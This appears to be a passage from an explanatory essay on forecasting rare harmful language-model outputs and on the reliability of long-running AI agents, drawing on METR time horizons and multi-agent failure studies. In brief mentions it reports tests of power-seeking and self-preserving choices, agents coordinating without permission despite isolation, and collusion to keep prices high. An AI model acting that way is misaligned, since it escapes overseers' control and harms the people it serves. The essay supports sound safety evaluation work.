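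A failure-free record can stop being reliable evidence when people use the software differently, even if the code doesn't change. Suppose a service handles 30,000 requests without a failure, which bounds its failure rate at one in 10,000. If only one request in 1,000 uses a certain feature, the record includes about 30 uses of it, which bound the feature's own failure rate at only about 10%. If a new customer uses the feature in every request, up to a tenth of those requests could fail, which would still be consistent with the record. CrowdStrike's 21st field was an extreme case because it had not been used before.

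### Forecasting rare language-model behaviour

A developer who sends a language model 1,000 test queries and sees no dangerous answer can claim, by the rule of three, that fewer than about three queries in 1,000 produce one. If users send billions of queries, that could still mean millions of dangerous answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how to get more information from the same queries by measuring how close each one came to producing a dangerous answer.

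They measure the elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to a particular query shows the behaviour in question. If 2 of 100 answers to a query contain dangerous instructions, the estimate is 2%. When the behaviour is producing a specific piece of text, the developer can calculate the probability from the model's token probabilities, without sampling.

Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, which are the largest quantiles of the distribution. The highest 1% of values indicates the worst to expect among 100 queries, and the highest 0.001% indicates the worst among 100,000. A test with 1,000 queries can't measure the highest 0.001%, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate:

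1. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. For each of the ten highest scores, they take the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high.
3. They fit a straight line to these ten points and extend it to rarer queries.

They call this the Gumbel-tail method. In extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, the largest values from many different distributions come to follow the Gumbel distribution. When they do, the logarithm in step 2 falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises. The theory also allows two other kinds of distribution, so the straight line is an assumption to check against data.

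Here is an invented example in which the line passes through the first two rows:

| Share of queries at or above this level | Score | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% | test |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% | test |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 6.5% | forecast |

The score rises by about 0.41 each time the share falls by a factor of ten. No query in the test produced a dangerous answer more often than once in 10,000 attempts, yet the forecast for a million queries includes one that produces one about once in 15 attempts.

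Conventional software rarely offers a measure like this. Littlewood and Strigini observe that it fails because of specific combinations of events rather than too much of some identifiable stress, so a passed test usually doesn't show how close the program came to failing. Patriot was an exception because the shift in its range gate grew steadily.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results from separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They also tried a simpler log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

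The table shows the results for worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability in the larger set:

| | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error (powers of ten) | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten means a forecast is wrong by a factor of about 50, and an error of 2.4 means a factor of about 250. Forecasts that are too low are dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is. The Gumbel-tail method errs towards caution, because its forecasts are too low less often than the half expected from an unbiased method.

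Jones and colleagues describe these forecasts as high-quality, which seems generous when the typical error was a factor of 50. They report that 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. The mean error fell from about 2.0 powers of ten with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000. But most of the probabilities were tiny, so the absolute error averaged less than two percentage points despite the large relative errors.

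The method did better in a smaller experiment that was closer to real misuse. The researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The mean error was 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5.

The researchers also tested whether different system prompts, the standing instructions developers give a model, would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions. The mean error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. But the model was answering multiple-choice questions and might behave differently when it can act freely.

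### When deployment queries differ from test queries

The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution and differ only in number. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when this is false, as it may be when attackers adapt their queries to the model or users find new uses for it. The deployments in their experiments were also at most 1,000 times the size of the test, so a forecast for billions of queries would rely on the line staying straight well beyond the range they checked.

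A forecast can fail even if the distributions match. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) analyses a rare type of case that the test sample happens to miss. Suppose one query in 10,000 belongs to such a type and is far more dangerous than the rest. The chance that a test of 1,000 queries contains none of them, while a deployment of 100,000 contains at least one, is:

0.9999^1,000 × (1 − 0.9999^100,000) ≈ 90%

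The ten highest scores then all come from ordinary queries, so a line fitted to them contains no information about the dangerous type. A good fit would not reveal the problem.

Other researchers have since extended the forecasts or improved the measurements behind them:

- *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates each query's risk more efficiently and uses extreme value theory to forecast the worst risk among unseen queries. Its data consisted of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries, split at random into 30% for testing and 70% for deployment. If the split treated each paraphrase separately, the test set almost certainly contained some version of nearly every deployment query. That makes it an easy test of whether forecasts carry over to new queries.
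- *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers a way to estimate the probability of an individual rare event, and suggests using the results as inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecasts.
- *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a method that estimates how often prompts from a specified distribution produce a behaviour, without access to the model's internals. It reports that OpenAI's simulations of deployment lose precision when behaviours are very rare.

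Even with better estimates, developers still need to choose the right distribution of queries. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers keep measuring elicitation probabilities on current queries after release and update the forecast. This would make the forecast less vulnerable to changes in use, but developers would see a new kind of query only after people had started sending it.

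## AI agents in long runs

An AI agent writes much of its own input, so after an hour of work that input may be unlike anything its testers tried.

### What agents inherit and what is new

An agent is a program, so it can fail in the ways other programs do. Its record of actions grows during a run, and it reads the clock as well as files and databases that other people change. Two agents that edit the same file can overwrite each other's work. If the model server's results depend on how it batches requests, other users' traffic can change an agent's answers. Engineers can address these problems with the usual remedies, such as locks, restarts and recorded inputs.

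Agents also differ from most software in ways that make them harder to predict:

- Their behaviour comes from training. Developers adjust a model's weights until its outputs score well, and nobody writes a rule for each situation. A programmer can find and correct the line that makes the hospital's ticket machine store the weekday. If an agent refunds the same order twice, there may be no such line to find, and no document that defines the right action for every message a customer might send.
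- Their actions are open-ended. The ticket machine can only print the next number or start again at 1, while an agent with access to a command line can write any command. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, calculate that a model with 50,000 possible tokens can produce about 9.5 × 10^93 different sequences of just 20 tokens. Permissions can limit what those commands do, but nobody can list them all in advance.
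- They reuse their own text. Other programs also feed earlier results into later steps, but usually in a fixed form such as a number or a date. An agent's record contains its plans, guesses and mistakes as ordinary sentences, and any of them can influence what the model does next.

### One refund request

Hydari and Iqbal use the example of a customer support agent that handles a refund dispute. They distinguish several layers where two runs of the same request can start to differ. The table applies these layers to the refund:

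| Where the runs differ | Example | What a developer must fix or record to repeat the run |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of token | A random draw selects a different tool | Random seed and sampling settings |
| The model's calculation | A different batch changes the rounding | Model version, hardware, software and batching |
| The text the model receives | A search retrieves another version of the refund policy | The exact text |
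| Interpretation of the output | The software rejects a badly formatted command and asks for another | Validation rules and timing |
| Tools and surroundings | The order's status has changed since the last run | The tools' replies |

Suppose the model is about to name a tool. With Hydari and Iqbal's invented scores, it has these chances of choosing each one:

| Tool | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
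|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 63.7% | 86.9% |
| Escalate the case | 20.2% | 8.7% |
| Ask for clarification | 14.2% | 4.3% |
| Deny the request | 1.9% | 0.1% |

To choose, the software draws a number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, any number below 0.637 selects the lookup, and a number from there up to 0.839 selects escalation. A draw of 0.60 and a draw of 0.70 therefore lead to different actions:

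1. With 0.60, the agent looks up the order, learns that the courier lost the parcel, and issues a refund within seconds.
2. With 0.70, the agent sends the case to a member of staff. Nobody has looked up the order yet, and the customer waits until the next day.

A tool's name is usually several tokens long, and one changed token is enough to name another tool. Two runs that differ this way can keep diverging even if all later random draws match.

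With these probabilities, two runs choose the same tool 47% of the time. If an agent made five such choices, two runs would match on all five about 2% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the figures are 76% and 26%. Many of the mismatched runs could still end in the same refund, so these percentages exaggerate how much the outcomes differ.

A fixed seed repeats the random draws, but the order database can still change between runs. Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging the whole run, including the text the model received, every tool's reply and every retry. They also recommend that software check actions before carrying them out, especially those that affect money or customers. Such a check could block a second refund for the same order, whichever layer caused the agent to attempt one.

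### How small error rates add up

If an agent succeeds at each step with probability p, and one failed step ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is p^n. With 99% success per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to some level s:

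number of steps = ln s ÷ ln p

| Success per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Chance of completing 1,000 steps | Steps at which the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 13% | almost 0 | 34 |
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

Raising an agent's success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% would barely change its score on a test of single steps, but would let it complete tasks about ten times as long with the same overall chance of success. Conversely, a slight drop in reliability after an update could leave short tasks almost unaffected but cause most long ones to fail.

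The calculation assumes that every step is equally reliable, that failures are independent, and that the agent never recovers from a mistake. If an agent instead notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, its effective failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether reliability stays the same from step to step. They gave models a dictionary that mapped common five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge.

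All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

The decline could have come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced each model's record with an artificial one that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone accounts for some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of errors self-conditioning. They suggest that it arises because models are trained to continue text in the most likely way, and after a page of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation.

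Larger models completed more turns but were no less prone to self-conditioning. Models trained to reason at length before answering weren't affected by earlier mistakes. In a separate test of how many steps a model could carry out in a single turn, GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best, 432.

This is good evidence that an agent's mistakes can make further mistakes more likely, because the researchers changed the share of errors directly. It is weaker evidence about how well agents perform in real work. A real agent could write a short program to add the numbers, and the main measure counts a run as failed after one wrong total, even if the model later corrects it.

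*Vending-Bench*, which Backlund and Petersson published in 2025, is closer to ordinary work. An agent runs a simulated vending machine business for more than 20 million tokens, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The better models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went wrong. An agent might misread a delivery schedule, forget an order, or drift into irrelevant activity and rarely recover. These breakdowns had no clear connection with when the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once, became full, so running out of room doesn't seem to be the main cause. A later version, Vending-Bench 2, simulates a full year and scores agents on their final bank balance.

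### A half-life for AI agents

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that agents can complete. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs agents on the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. An agent with a four-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a person four hours in minutes, and it can't necessarily run unattended for four hours.

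*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing is the same for each minute the task would take a person. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, as in radioactive decay, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

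This model predicts every other horizon from the 50% one:

80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon = ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

By the same formula, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the formula's prediction, given the noise in the data.

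The prediction was much less accurate for a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. On METR's original set of tasks, the model's 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes. The prediction would therefore put its 80% horizon at about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes.

People don't fit a constant failure rate well either. In METR's data, they succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. At a constant rate, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%.

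Hamilton (2026) therefore fitted a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change with task length t:

chance of success = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the overall time scale, and k sets how the failure rate changes during the task. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. At k = 0.6, it drops by 24% each time the length doubles. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and 0.37 for people. He took this to mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it gets through the early part of a task, and that people correct their errors better than agents do.

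In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted that his constant rate was probably wrong. The consequences for Opus 4.5 are considerable if we start from its measured 50% horizon:

| Assumed k | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant rate) | 93 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 0.6 (typical agent, according to Ord) | 44 minutes | 15 seconds |
| 0.37 (people) | 14 minutes | 0.2 seconds |

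METR's figure of 27 minutes falls between the last two rows. This puzzled Ord, because Hamilton's method, applied directly to Opus 4.5, gave a k that looked similar to that of other agents. He suspects noise, since there is little data on any single model.

The last column mainly shows how much a forecast of high reliability depends on the assumed curve. It can't be taken literally, because no useful task lasts a fifth of a second. METR's curve, the log-logistic, fits the data about as well as the Weibull, and Hamilton found that each was better for seven models. Yet the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth of the log-logistic's, according to Ord. Hamilton estimates that METR would need more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell the curves apart where failures are as rare as one in 10,000.

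### Uneven tasks

The failure rate can seem to fall during a task even if it never does. Suppose half of the tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 8 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour. The rate is constant within each task:

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 50% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 25% | 55% |
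| 4 hours | 71% | 6% | 38% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 25% |

If the overall failure rate were constant, the average success rate would fall from 71% at 1 hour to about 6% at 8 hours. It falls only to 25% because the successes at 8 hours come almost entirely from easy tasks. In this example the 80% horizon is about 37 minutes and the 50% horizon is about 2.4 hours, a ratio of 0.26, which is close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. A wider spread of difficulty would make the ratio smaller.

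*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that if an agent's 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon on METR's type of curve, its failure rate within each task could be falling, constant or rising. Ord had raised a less general version of this possibility in a footnote in 2025. For Opus 4.5 the ratio is about 9%, so its horizons alone aren't enough to tell whether it becomes more reliable as it works. Zhao also cites an analysis by Moss in which allowing for uneven difficulty changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

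### What repeated runs show

Running an agent several times on each task can show whether its failure rate changes during the task. If the rate is constant, two independent runs are as likely to both succeed as a single run of a similar task twice as long. The task length at which both runs succeed half the time should therefore be half the ordinary 50% horizon. It should be less than half if failure rates fall during a task, and more than half if they rise.

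Zhao applied this reasoning to METR's records. For the leading models, the median estimates imply that the two-run horizon is about 70% of the ordinary one on METR's newer tasks and 76% on the original set. This points towards a failure rate that rises within tasks, the opposite of what Hamilton inferred. Zhao also summarises a study by Merlet Echavarría of four runs in a row. The 50% horizon for four successes was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for one, whereas a constant failure rate would make it four times shorter.

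The evidence for a rising rate is fragile. On the original tasks, the rise remains for all five leading models when Zhao compares only runs from separate batches. But on the newer tasks, it disappears for all ten leading models when the analysis includes only tasks for which METR timed people directly rather than estimating their times. Runs that share a hidden condition, such as a broken tool, would also agree too often and make the rate seem to rise. The paper is a preprint by a single author, who reports checking proofs that AI assistants had largely derived.

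Even if the rate does rise, the agent may not be deteriorating, because a task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as hard for the agent. Zhao concludes that finding out would require testing agents on the same task at several lengths.

Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, all of a model's repeated runs on a METR task had the same outcome, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. An agent with a 50% success rate on four-hour tasks may therefore complete some of them almost every time and others almost never. A company considering an agent for a particular job will learn more about whether it can do that job from a few trials of it than from the agent's time horizon.

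### The latest time horizons

METR's original tasks became too easy to measure the best agents precisely. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so few remained that could show where it would start to fail. The estimates also became more sensitive to the choice of analysis. METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

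In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

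If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and the failure rate is constant throughout a task, agents will reach 99% success on week-long tasks about 22 months after they reach 50%. If the failure rate instead falls as a task goes on, with k = 0.6, the delay is about three years.

METR's horizons may also overstate what agents can do in ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites limits that METR listed for its original tasks. Software scores the tasks, no other agents are involved, and very few of the tasks punish mistakes. The November update covers some tasks that call for judgement, and agents did worse on these. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

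Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with OpenAI's data on how its own staff use agents. Naam reports that the 80% horizon on this real work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's results predict. The data cover only five months at one company, but the comparison directly tests whether success on benchmark tasks carries over to other work.

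### Consistent and inconsistent failures

An agent that fails in the same way every time is easier to predict than one that fails differently on each run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one run to the next. They call variance's share of the total the error-incoherence. On coding tasks, they score each run by the tests its code passes. With a single test, worth 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the split looks like this:

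| Share of runs that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The researchers usually took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The models were more incoherent on questions where they reasoned longer or took more actions. This might be because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short runs on the same question. The longer runs were again more incoherent, although their average accuracy was similar.

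The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, but that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that searches for the minimum of a mathematical function. The larger of these models had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

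Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their experiments may not establish this, for several reasons.

The measure can rise just because a model improves. In the table, an agent that goes from always failing a test to passing it 90% of the time also goes from 0% to 90% incoherence, although it has become more useful and easier to predict. This can't fully explain the difference between long and short runs, where accuracy was similar, but it makes the results for model size harder to interpret.

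Inconsistent actions can also serve a consistent goal, as when a chess program varies its openings but always tries to win.

Finally, the main tasks had known right answers, so they gave little chance to see a model pursue the wrong goal. The researchers believe the training objectives matched the tasks reasonably well, but they accept that if developers train a capable model on a badly chosen objective, the resulting bias could come to dominate its errors.

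In 83% of the METR cases, every run had the same outcome. This is compatible with the finding that longer runs are less consistent, because METR's figure covers only success or failure. Ten runs can all fail a task in different ways, so a forecaster may know that the agent will fail but not what damage it will do.

### Noticing and repairing errors

Agents would complete far fewer long tasks if every mistake were final. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 40 hours. If we count each minute of human work as a step, the agent needs a success rate of 99.97% per step, or about one fatal error in 58 hours of work. Coding agents often write code that fails its first test, so they probably complete tasks this long largely by correcting their mistakes.

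Experiments also suggest that more reasoning helps. The reasoning models that Sinha and colleagues tested didn't make more mistakes when their record contained wrong totals. Hägele and colleagues found that giving models a larger reasoning budget improved their performance and slightly reduced incoherence in all but one of them. They think this is probably because models with larger budgets go back and correct themselves more often, but companies don't publish how these budgets work.

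Averaging several attempts also reduces variance. With o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, so averaging ten cut it to a tenth. The bias didn't change, because averaging doesn't remove mistakes that all the answers share. This method suits questions better than actions, because some actions, such as emailing a customer, can't be undone.

Repair also depends on a signal that something is wrong. A coding agent gets one when a test fails, but an agent that misunderstands what its user wants may get none, and its later work will then rest on the misunderstanding. This may partly explain why agents do worse on METR's judgement tasks, where no automatic check detects that an evaluation they have designed is useless.

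### Several agents at once

Developers often divide a long task among several agents, for example one that plans, one that writes code and one that reviews it. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues examined records of such systems and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups. Some come from flaws in the system's design, such as unclear roles. Others arise between agents, for instance when one withholds information that another needs. The rest involve poor checking of the final result. Many of these failures are also common in human teams, and better instructions can't prevent all of them.

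A reviewing agent helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the agent it reviews. Suppose a coding agent makes a serious error in 10% of tasks and the reviewer misses one error in ten. If the reviewer is equally likely to miss any kind of error, 1% of tasks end with an undetected error. If half of the errors come from a blind spot that both agents share, the reviewer misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, and the figure rises to 5.5%. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, so even a reviewer from another company may add less protection than it seems to. Knight and Leveson found the same weakness in programs written by separate teams of people.

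Agents can also get stuck in loops that none of them would start alone. If a reviewer keeps rejecting work and the writer keeps resubmitting it with small changes, the two can use up their budget without making progress, somewhat like the clients and server in a retry storm.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways that groups of agents with different owners can fail. Agents with the same goal may miscoordinate, as when two delivery agents book the same loading bay. Agents with different goals may conflict. Agents may also collude when people want them to compete, for instance by keeping prices high. In August 2026, METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had coordinated without permission.

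Testing each agent separately can't rule out behaviour that depends on what the agents exchange. A group of 1,200 agents contains 719,400 possible pairs and far more groups of three or more. Developers can reduce the problem by restricting which agents can communicate and recording what they send, provided the agents have no other channel, such as a shared file.
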